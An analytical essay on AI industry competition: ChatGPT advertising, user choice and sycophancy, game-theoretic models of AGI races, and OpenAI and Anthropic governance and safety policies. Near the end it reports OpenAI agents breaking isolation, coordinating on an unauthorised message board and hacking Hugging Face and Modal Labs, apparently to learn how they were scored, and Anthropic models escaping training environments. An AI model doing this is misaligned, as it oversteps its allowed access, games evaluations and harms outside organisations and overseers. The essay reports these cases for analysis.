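Altman once warned of a dystopian future in which ChatGPT tells people what to buy, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*. OpenAI nevertheless began testing advertisements in the United States in February 2026. They appear on the free version and the $8-a-month Go plan, but not on more expensive plans. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that advertisements will be clearly labelled and will not influence answers, and that it does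 not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. During the test, it also ruled out advertisements near topics such as health and politics. OpenAI says advertising is a way to give more people access, which is plausible, since by one estimate only about 5% of users were paying in early 2025.

By the end of August, OpenAI's advertising business was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to the company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that by late October the business covered 83 countries and had more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 two months earlier. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a purpose-built language model that infers what the user wants as the conversation unfolds and runs an auction among advertisers. In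 most campaigns, advertisers now pay for clicks or bid for results such as sales, so OpenAI has a stake in what users do after they see an ad.

Other companies have made different choices:

| Chatbot | Advertising in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | In the free and Go versions |
| Microsoft Copilot | In the chat |
| Google | In the AI answers in Search, but not in the Gemini app |
| Meta AI | Conversations help to target advertisements on Facebook and Instagram |
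| Claude | None |
| Perplexity | None, after earlier experiments |

Most of this comes from Zoltan (2026), *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?*, which also reports that Google is hiring someone to bring ads to Gemini. Google has twice denied having such plans, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Advertising Ads In Copilot*. The Standard's *Many AI companies will adopt advertising* reports that Anthropic doesn't plan to put ads in Claude and says this protects its users' data and interests. Anthropic also uses the absence of ads to sell Claude, and made fun of ChatGPT's ads in its first Super Bowl campaign, according to Insider.gr's *OpenAI*. People who dislike ads can therefore switch to another chatbot or pay for a plan without them, which is how defenders of competition hope it will work.

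OpenAI probably still has little incentive to slant its answers toward advertisers. Advertising income of $1 billion a year is about a dollar for each of its more than a billion weekly users, while a Go subscriber pays $96 a year. Losing one subscriber would cancel out the average advertising income from nearly a hundred users. But that incentive could grow. In the United States, only 43% of the users who could see advertisements do see them, according to Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* (2026). OpenAI also wants to explore "more native ways" for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT, and advertisements that blend into a conversation are harder to keep separate from the answers.

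Outsiders could test OpenAI's promise by putting the same questions to accounts with and without ads. This would expose an advertiser's direct influence on an answer, but it could miss a slower change. If OpenAI kept the versions of a model that led to more clicks, paying customers might get the same altered model, and the two sets of answers would match. El and Zou's results hint at what such selection could do, although their models only had to persuade, not weigh an advertiser's interests against a user's.

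### What users would choose if they knew more

OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, and defenders of the market can point out that a regulator would have taken far longer. Public complaints do work quickly against a fault that millions of people can see, but the withdrawal removed only an extreme case. In a 2025 preprint of their paper, Cheng and colleagues say they tested a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the update. That version already sided with the person in the wrong in all four disputes used in their experiments with imagined conflicts, and it caused no comparable outcry.

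Business buyers offer a better defence because they can test a model before they pay for it. A law firm can give two models a stack of contracts that its own lawyers have already checked and see which one finds more of the mistakes, and flattery won't improve a model's score. But the test protects the firm only on what it measures. If the firm instead asks its staff which assistant they enjoy using, it may repeat OpenAI's mistake. A buyer that wants a persuasive or clingy chatbot will test for those traits.

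Users may also know what they are getting and want it. Someone who has had a miserable day may prefer sympathy to an assessment of their faults, and it would be patronising to forbid it. De Freitas found in earlier research that companion apps can ease loneliness, so a user might reasonably put up with needy messages when they say goodbye. But many of the people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments did not seem to think they were choosing flattery. They often called the approving model "objective", "fair" or "honest", and in the preprint they mentioned its objectivity about as often as other participants mentioned the critical model's. Users could make an informed choice more easily if they could pick an encouraging or a critical style from a menu, but other people affected by that choice, such as a friend who never receives an apology, would still not have agreed to it.

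Users' choices are good at correcting faults that users notice at the time, such as grovelling praise, a companion chatbot that tries to stop them leaving, or code that breaks the same afternoon. But they tend to reward faults that feel like good service, such as advice that takes their side or a confident claim they cannot check. A company could guard against this by asking people a month later whether an answer had helped them. The results would arrive slowly, though, and a rival that trained on instant ratings might look better to anyone who tried both chatbots for an evening.

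## Would competing firms slow down if speed were dangerous?

Users' complaints would come too late to prevent a catastrophe. A company's owners would suffer in one too, which gives them a reason to be careful even without pressure from customers. That reason may not be enough, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose three firms are competing to build AGI, and the winner gets a prize worth 300. Each firm can work carefully or speed up, for instance by shortening its safety tests. Each firm that speeds up multiplies everyone's chance of survival by 0.96, and a catastrophe leaves all three with nothing. If all three are careful, each has a one-in-three chance of winning and an expected payoff of 100.

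Suppose one firm speeds up alone. Its chance of winning rises to 0.36, so it expects 0.96 × 0.36 × 300 = 103.7. If all three speed up, their chances of winning are equal again, but the chance of survival falls to about 0.885 and each expects 88.5. All three would prefer to return to 100. But a firm that then slows down alone has only a 0.28 chance of winning and expects 0.96² × 0.28 × 300 = 77.4.

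| Rivals that speed up | What a careful firm expects | What a speeding firm expects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 103.7 |
| One | 92.2 | 99.5 |
| Both | 77.4 | 88.5 |

Each firm does better by speeding up, whatever the others do, but when they all speed up, they all end up worse off than if none had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The firms fully understand the danger, but each considers only the extra risk to itself and not the risk to everyone else. The first firm to speed up gains 3.7 and makes its two rivals lose a combined 15.7. The public could lose far more, but the firms do not take its losses into account.

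A common rule that limits every competitor at once would solve the firms' problem. It would raise each firm's expected payoff from 88.5 to 100, so all three should welcome it. Promises to be careful would be weaker, because a firm that trusts the others to keep theirs gains 3.7 by breaking its own. A charge on speeding would work if it exceeded 11.1, the most a firm can gain by speeding up.

Greater danger can also make firms careful. If each speeding firm reduced the chance of survival by more than 7.4%, no firm would gain by being the first to speed up. But if all three were already racing, no firm would gain by slowing down alone until the reduction per firm passed 16%. Between 7.4% and 16%, no firm gains by changing its speed alone, whether all three are careful or all three are racing, so the outcome depends on what each expects the others to do.

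### More rivals and more information

Real firms can choose how much safety to give up, and some are better at building AI than others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) includes both features in its model. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If it doesn't, there is a disaster and every team gets nothing.

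The result depends on how much the teams dislike losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. At 0, it doesn't mind who wins. The formulas give the following chances of disaster when the maximum capability is 2, so that the gap between two teams can be up to twice what a team gains by dropping every precaution:

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
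|---|---|---|---|
| Two, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information raises the risk because teams learn from it when they need to gamble. A team that knows nothing about anyone's ability, including its own, treats itself as average, but one that learns it is weak can hope to win only by cutting safety. When everyone's capability is public, a close rival also gives the leader a reason to cut safety. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win with a level just below 0.2, and it would, because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore cuts its own safety to 0.3, where the second team could win only by making disaster certain. The leader still wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster.

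However, when enmity is low and capability matters little, the race can be safer if all capabilities are public than if each team knows only its own. More teams usually raise the risk, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. For example, with an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, the risk is 3% with two such teams and 1.3% with five, because a weak team that has taken chances is less likely to beat four others than one.

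Since enmity causes so much of the danger, the firms could make the race safer by sharing the winnings. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a pledge by every firm to donate part of any enormous profit to good causes. If two teams each pledged half and valued the donations as highly as their own success, an enmity of 1 would act like an enmity of 0.5, and the risk with public capabilities would fall from 42% to 23%. Bova and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a company that won such a race might be powerful enough to break its pledge.

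*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical number, the firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

A firm may keep racing even when speed is dangerous, because it cannot escape a catastrophe by leaving the race. Imagine that three evenly matched firms compete for a prize of 300, that the winner's AI has a one-in-five chance of causing a disaster, and that a disaster would cost each firm 1,000, whether or not it took part. A firm that races expects 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120. If it drops out, the other two race on, and it expects −200. All three would prefer that nobody built AGI, but each stays in the race.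 *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different kind of model, and calls these conditions the "suicide region". It argues that well-designed liability could still deter firms from releasing unsafe AGI, although a firm cannot pay more in damages than it owns.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on its danger depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because the firms spend some of them on safety. In that case, a government that restricted computing power could make AGI more dangerous. UChicago Harris (2026), the public-policy school where two of the three researchers work, reports that they see merit in limiting the number of competitors and in a government-backed AI project that puts safety first.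 Limiting competitors would also concentrate power, though, so it may make AGI more dangerous in another way.

### When profit-seeking firms hold back

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought it would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. Both men run leading AI companies, and a pause would preserve their lead over smaller rivals.

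Two firms might sometimes restrain themselves without an enforceable agreement. A later paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), works out when. In its model, safety research advances at a steady rate, more slowly than the firms can develop AI. There is no danger while the most capable AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research.

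To see what the formulas imply, suppose that developing AI at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 15% a year, and that safety research moves half as fast. Suppose also that racing carries a constant risk of disaster. There are then three possible outcomes:

- If the risk is below 2.5% a year, joint restraint cannot last.
- If it is between 2.5% and 10% a year, the firms may either race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other.
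- If it is above 10% a year, endless racing is no longer stable, but restraint is.

When both firms race, each firm's profits grow by 5% a year (20% minus 15%). When both go at half speed, profits grow by 2.5%, so slowing down together is worthwhile only if it avoids a risk of more than 2.5% a year, which is the lower limit. The upper limit is 10% because a firm that slows down while its rival races loses half of its own 20%.

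These numbers are invented but fairly ordinary for a fast-growing industry. With them, two well-informed firms would keep racing at a risk just below 2.5% a year, which adds up to about 22% over a decade. That would be a sensible decision for their shareholders, because the calculation counts only their lost profits. The firms would be more willing to slow down if they also cared about the harm to other people.

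Firms are more likely to hold back when safety research moves faster, because they then give up less growth by keeping pace with it. More patient firms are also more likely to hold back. But firms whose AI is already far beyond what safety research can handle may keep racing even when the danger is high, because they would have to wait a long time for the research to catch up, and their existing systems would remain dangerous in the meantime.

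Restraint is also harder when firms can hide their progress. AI companies often have more capable systems internally than the ones they sell. In the model, a firm that breaks an understanding can build a lead before its rival sees the new AI and responds. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 8% a year, restraint can survive a delay of about 14 months if racing carries a risk of 3% a year, and about six years if the risk is 5%. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators, such as METR, follow their internal research.

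*Racing to Ruin* models two competing firms that cannot start again once they stop. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop at some point, because the first to stop knows that its rival will see this and have no reason to go on. If they find out slowly enough, both can keep racing indefinitely, which makes disaster certain. A firm also has little reason to stop if it thinks its rival probably never will, and when trust is low enough, the firms race until disaster comes.

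Better monitoring can also backfire when trust is moderate. If a firm can quickly see whether its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for the rival to go first. If both wait, neither stops. Even faster monitoring solves this problem, because each firm can stop, confident that the other will follow almost at once.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information usually makes a race more dangerous. But in their model, teams choose a safety level once and cannot react to each other, so they can use information only to judge how much risk they need to take. Firms that can watch and respond to each other can also use it to check that rivals are holding back. An inspector might therefore do more good by reporting whether a company is keeping to an agreed limit than by publishing how far ahead it is.

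### How much would a common rule change?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between racing and a common rule. It covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research, but it also means the labs spend longer with dangerous systems.

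Three racing labs get through this period in 18 months. They take 69 months if they follow a common rule that maximises their combined profits, allowing for the risk.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
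| Common rule, with a delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan bases the effect of safety research on the scenario's estimate that strict safety rules would reduce the risk to 40%. Gan also assumes that the racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research and 5% on safety, that computing power doubles every six months, and that the winner gets half of the industry's eventual value.

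Gan then sets how much an early arrival improves a lab's chance of winning, choosing a value that makes three labs spend half of their computing power on capability research. Because this level of racing is built into the model, the model can only estimate what a rule would change if real labs raced this hard, and isn't evidence that they do.

The difference has a similar cause to the one in the three-firm example. A racing lab will accept another month's delay only if it lowers the total risk, measured as the sum of the monthly risks, by 0.083. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough, which makes up for the labs getting their money a month later. Racing adds 0.005 to that threshold because each lab counts only its own third of the danger it creates, and another 0.075 because each lab fears losing the prize. A common rule removes that fear because everyone slows down together.

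The 69 months should not be taken as a forecast. Computing power grows about 2,900-fold in that period, while the labs use almost none of it for capability research. Investors might well stop paying for so many chips if AI were hardly improving. The version that caps the delay at a year is more plausible, but it still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

A common rule also brings smaller benefits if racing is less dangerous. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe from racing, the rule lowers it to 3.8%. If the assumed chance is below about 12%, the model cannot explain why the labs would use exactly half of their computing power for capability research. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of a catastrophe are 5% to 10%, but these don't assume a full-speed race, so Gan expects the right figure for the model to be higher.

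One lab slowing down alone can achieve much less than a common rule. If a single lab slows to the pace set by the rule, its two rivals reduce their capability research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one under the common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that rivals will slow down when one firm makes a believable commitment. In Gan's model, however, a modest slowdown by one lab makes its rivals speed up if the prize is small compared with what every surviving lab keeps.

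A rule could require more safety work and leave speed alone, like the White House Accord that six companies signed in September 2026. Gan finds that if all three labs raised their spending on safety from 5% to 25% of their computing power, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. This is a substantial gain, although the labs respond to the lower danger by racing harder. (Gan also finds that labs would stop racing if they all published every finding at once, an ideal that actual open releases do not reach.)

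A limit on speed would be hard to enforce because each lab would gain from breaking it in secret, so inspectors would need access to research that companies normally hide. Competition law is another obstacle because it usually forbids rivals to agree on how much to produce. Gan suggests treating agreements on safety or the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not show that exempting them would be harmless. A rule in only one country would also leave foreign competitors free to race.

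Companies that call for such rules may want to keep out smaller rivals, as Andreessen suspects, but the models suggest that they may also sincerely want to slow down and be unable to unless their rivals do too. A company can have both motives, since a limit on new AI models can make the industry safer while protecting the companies that already have good ones. A chief executive's call for regulation is therefore weak evidence of motive. The details of the proposed rule are better evidence, such as whether it would restrict the leading companies' own research or mainly burden newcomers.

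### What people did in an experimental race

In these models, firms calculate their best choice correctly, but people may not. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race for money. They analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for slower AI development, funded part of the work.

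Participants played in pairs, each taking the role of a company. In every round they chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The unsafe choice also paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

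A winner who had always chosen unsafe development had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all their earnings from the race, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen it half of the time faced half that risk, and the losing player faced no such risk.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would choose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk, measured with a separate gamble, would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. People chose unsafe development 56% of the time in both groups. At that rate, a winner in the 90% group had about a one-in-two chance of losing everything. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, and people in it chose unsafe development somewhat more often, 64% of the time.

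Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns. In one analysis, the odds that a player chose unsafe development were more than twice as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round. This fits the idea that one firm's risk-taking spreads to its rivals. But the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and trying several explanations after seeing the data makes it more likely that one will fit by chance. In another analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the link was weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

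The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is even weaker. In one version of the analysis, players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, but only when both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, and the result was barely statistically significant. In a simpler version, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose unsafe development, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

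The experiment also lacks the shared danger that matters most in the models. An unsafe choice threatened only the player who made it, and only if that player won. Every participant had a rival, so there is no comparison group of people without one. Since the unsafe choice paid more in every round, some players may have chosen it just for the money. At most, the experiment gives a reason to test whether people copy a rival's risky choices.

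Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. The models differed widely in how they responded to opponents, and some could repeat the rules but couldn't keep track of the race. Simulations like these are therefore a poor substitute for studying people, let alone companies.

### What the models leave out

In the models, firms can race towards a disaster even when all of them understand the danger and would prefer to slow down. The models can't show that real AI companies are in this position, because nobody knows how much danger an extra month of speed adds or how much a company would gain by building AGI a month before its rivals. No one has estimated either quantity from what companies do.

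The gain from arriving first may be smaller in reality than in the models. If customers can easily switch to a better product later, a company can come second and still do well. In Gan's model, halving the effect of an early arrival on a lab's chance of winning lengthens the race from 18 to 29 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. But some company leaders may think the first AGI will determine humanity's future. They would then have much more at stake than profit, and might take greater risks to stop a rival from winning.

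Safety work doesn't always slow a company down, since some of it also makes the product more reliable. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that companies in fierce competition will fund much of this work but not research on rare catastrophes. It cites reports that leading companies have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities as evidence of this neglect. Models that assume safety work slows a company down therefore describe work against catastrophes much better than work on reliability.

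Most of the models also assume that firms agree about the danger, but real companies don't. When firms disagree, a single overconfident one can start a race that would not otherwise happen, which is similar to Scott Alexander's worry about the least careful developer. In the earlier example, three firms compete for 300. If each firm that speeds up now reduces everyone's chance of survival by 10%, and all of them know this, they can all stay careful, because a firm that speeds up alone expects 97.2 instead of 100. But a firm that wrongly thinks speed is safe will speed up. A second firm then expects 87.5 if it follows and 86.4 if it stays careful, so it follows, and the third firm does the same.

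Firms can cause a race by assuming they are already in one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the claim that racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. It argues that racing is less beneficial than its supporters think and makes opponents more likely to race too. If so, a company that cuts its safety tests because it expects a rival to do the same may prompt the rival to cut its own.

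The models mostly address what is best for the firms, which may differ from what is best for everyone else. They generally leave out patients who would die waiting for a drug that AGI could have discovered sooner, which is a reason to go faster than the firms would choose together, and most of the people a catastrophe would kill, which is a reason to go slower. A common rule the companies wrote for themselves could therefore set the wrong pace for the public, even if every company followed it.

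## What have AI companies done when safety and profit conflicted?

AI companies have several times had to choose between taking a precaution and keeping income or a lead over rivals. Companies that drop a precaution often blame their competitors, and the race models predict that competition will sometimes be the real reason. But a company with no competitors might drop the same precaution to save money, or because its managers had stopped believing in it. If competition was the cause, the company would have kept the precaution had its rivals faced the same restriction. Nobody can test this directly, but the timing of the decision, internal records and the conduct of other companies can provide partial evidence.

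### Who has the final say at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies have tried to write their priorities into their legal structure, so that investors cannot just demand the most profitable course. In 2019 OpenAI, until then a pure non-profit, created a company that could take investors' money. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to the non-profit. The non-profit's board controlled the company and had no duty to increase shareholders' profits.

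In November 2023 the board used this control to fire Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that he was chief executive again five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees who owned valuable stakes in the company. Two of the three directors who had fired him resigned. The board could legally have ignored this pressure, but Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him, so the directors risked being left in charge of a company with no staff. Competition for researchers therefore probably contributed to the reversal. However, the board complained about Altman's candour with the directors, not about a particular safety decision, so the episode is a poor example of safety losing to profit.

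OpenAI later gave up the limit on returns, explaining in December 2024 that investors putting in such large sums wanted ordinary shares. It also planned to end the non-profit's control, but dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Since October 2025 OpenAI has been a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated social purpose alongside profit. The non-profit appoints those directors, and Delaware's attorney general insisted that on safety and security they consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns.

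Training is expensive, so OpenAI would have needed outside money even without rivals, but its rivals' spending affected how much it needed. State attorneys general, who had no stake in the company, then preserved some of the protections that investors wanted to remove. Those protections may not last. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the agreement.

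Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it is also a public benefit corporation. In October 2026 it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies must submit before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The directors largely decide how much weight to give each. Anthropic also told investors it could not assure them that it would achieve its purpose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

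Lawyers who drafted Anthropic's structure, writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), describe the public-benefit form as one that allows directors to pursue a social purpose as well as profit. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic itself argues that the form does not by itself make directors accountable for doing so. It therefore gave a trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, the right to elect a majority of the board. The filing divides votes and profits among five classes of shares:

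| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |
| F | The seven founders | 50.1% of all votes on general matters | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

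The trust has less power than the last row suggests. It picks three of the seven directors on its own, and other shareholders elect three more in votes that the founders control. The trust also nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but it needs the consent of a board committee that the founders are likely to dominate, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had earlier raised a similar doubt, because a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers.

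Public investors therefore cannot force Anthropic to put profit ahead of safety, but the trust may not be able to make it prioritize safety. The founders will decide most conflicts between the two. They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which should weaken their personal interest in profit. However, the structure protects them only from shareholders, and they can still lose customers who prefer OpenAI's latest model.

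### Safety promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on catastrophic risks, lets OpenAI loosen its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

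This is reasonable for some dangers. If criminals can already get detailed help with hacking from a rival's model, OpenAI protects few people by refusing the same help. It is less reasonable when the danger is a model escaping its makers' control, since a second badly controlled model adds to the risk from the first. If every company had such a clause, one careless developer could lower the standard for all of them.

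If OpenAI invokes the clause, outsiders will at least know that it did so because of a competitor. But a company can also weaken a promise by rewriting its policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had previously committed to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped this commitment.

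Anthropic argued in the new policy that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted by PC Gamer. Scott Alexander used similar reasoning in 2015 to argue against publishing research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

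This is unusually direct evidence that competition can weaken a safety promise, because the company gave competition as its reason. Anthropic also had no public shareholders to please at the time. But blaming rivals is more flattering than admitting that a pause would be expensive. Semafor reports that a board member defended the change by saying it gave the company more flexibility, which a company without competitors would also value. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version partly as a fix for shortcomings it had found in more than two years of using the policy.

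Internal forecasts could help distinguish between these explanations. If they showed that the old promise was about to force a pause, avoiding the pause probably mattered more than fixing flaws in the policy. Anthropic could also offer to restore the promise once its main rivals made the same one. If they did and Anthropic still refused, competition would be a poor explanation. The policy does have an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors", which Anthropic kept in version 3.4, in force from July 2026.

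### What a pause would cost Anthropic

Amodei has argued that safety helps Anthropic commercially because businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). But in its 2026 filing, the company warned that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less cautious competitors, as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Both can be true, since customers pay for control over a model's everyday behaviour but not for a pause to prevent a rare catastrophe. The warning is weak evidence that safety has slowed Anthropic down. Companies list every risk they can think of in these filings, partly because investors may sue over one they left out.

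The third quarter of 2026 is better evidence of how falling behind affects a company's revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% that quarter, down from 145% the quarter before. Zvi thinks this was because its models were weaker relative to its rivals', particularly OpenAI's, though he also mentions that people may simply use less AI in the summer. Growth of 45% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. If Zvi is right about the cause, a short spell behind the leader slowed Anthropic's growth a great deal without endangering its business.

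Anthropic could probably also afford to wait a few months. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and must pay $70.7 billion on purchase commitments and leases in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). A long pause would be much harder. The commitments total $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, and much of this runs to 2045. Customers mostly pay by usage, but many computing costs are fixed, so slower growth could leave Anthropic short of cash and at risk of default, as it acknowledges in a passage summarised in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

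Anthropic chose to sign these contracts, and competition gave it a reason to, because a company without enough chips cannot serve its customers or train its next model. But each contract also makes a future pause more expensive, even if every rival pauses too. A common rule would remove the fear of losing customers to a faster company, but Anthropic would still owe the money it committed under the contracts.

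### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had hacked the companies Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The evaluation group METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

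*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a September New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot".

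Competition may not be to blame, because the agents were taking a test of dangerous abilities at the time, which is itself a kind of safety work. Anthropic's models had also escaped their training environments and hacked real organisations, according to *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026). Secure testing may be hard for any developer, however careful, or competition may have made both companies careless. We can't tell which from two companies in the same race. A useful comparison would be a laboratory that ran similar tests without commercial rivals.

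Outsiders could learn more from the warnings inside OpenAI. If executives refused a precaution because it would have delayed a model until after a rival's launch, competition caused at least part of the failure. If they refused because they thought the warnings were mistaken, they showed poor judgement, which could also happen at a company with no rivals. California's lawyers have an interest in obtaining records of the warnings and of how executives responded. The suit could also make OpenAI pay for harm to people who were never its customers.

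Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training its own models, and that he had felt it "viscerally". So a company in a race can pause without an agreement with its rivals, at least when the danger has become public and embarrassing. But OpenAI paused only after the agents had broken into other companies' systems, and a pause that comes after the harm would be too late in a catastrophe.

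### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says that the company objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

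Competition could have played a part, since AI companies guard their research closely to stop rivals from copying it. But METR does not compete with OpenAI, and companies also control what outsiders learn to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. Employers in uncompetitive industries fire people for mishandling information too. It would help to know what the researchers disclosed and how OpenAI treats similar breaches by employees who do not work on safety. If a rival could have used the disclosed information to train better models, the competitive explanation becomes more plausible. If the information only revealed failures in OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI had more reason to worry about its reputation or legal liability.

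Whatever the reason, the dispute affects how well outside evaluation can work. An evaluator sees a small part of a large company and relies on employees to say where the problems are. If employees think they could lose their jobs for speaking frankly, the evaluator may miss the most important problems.

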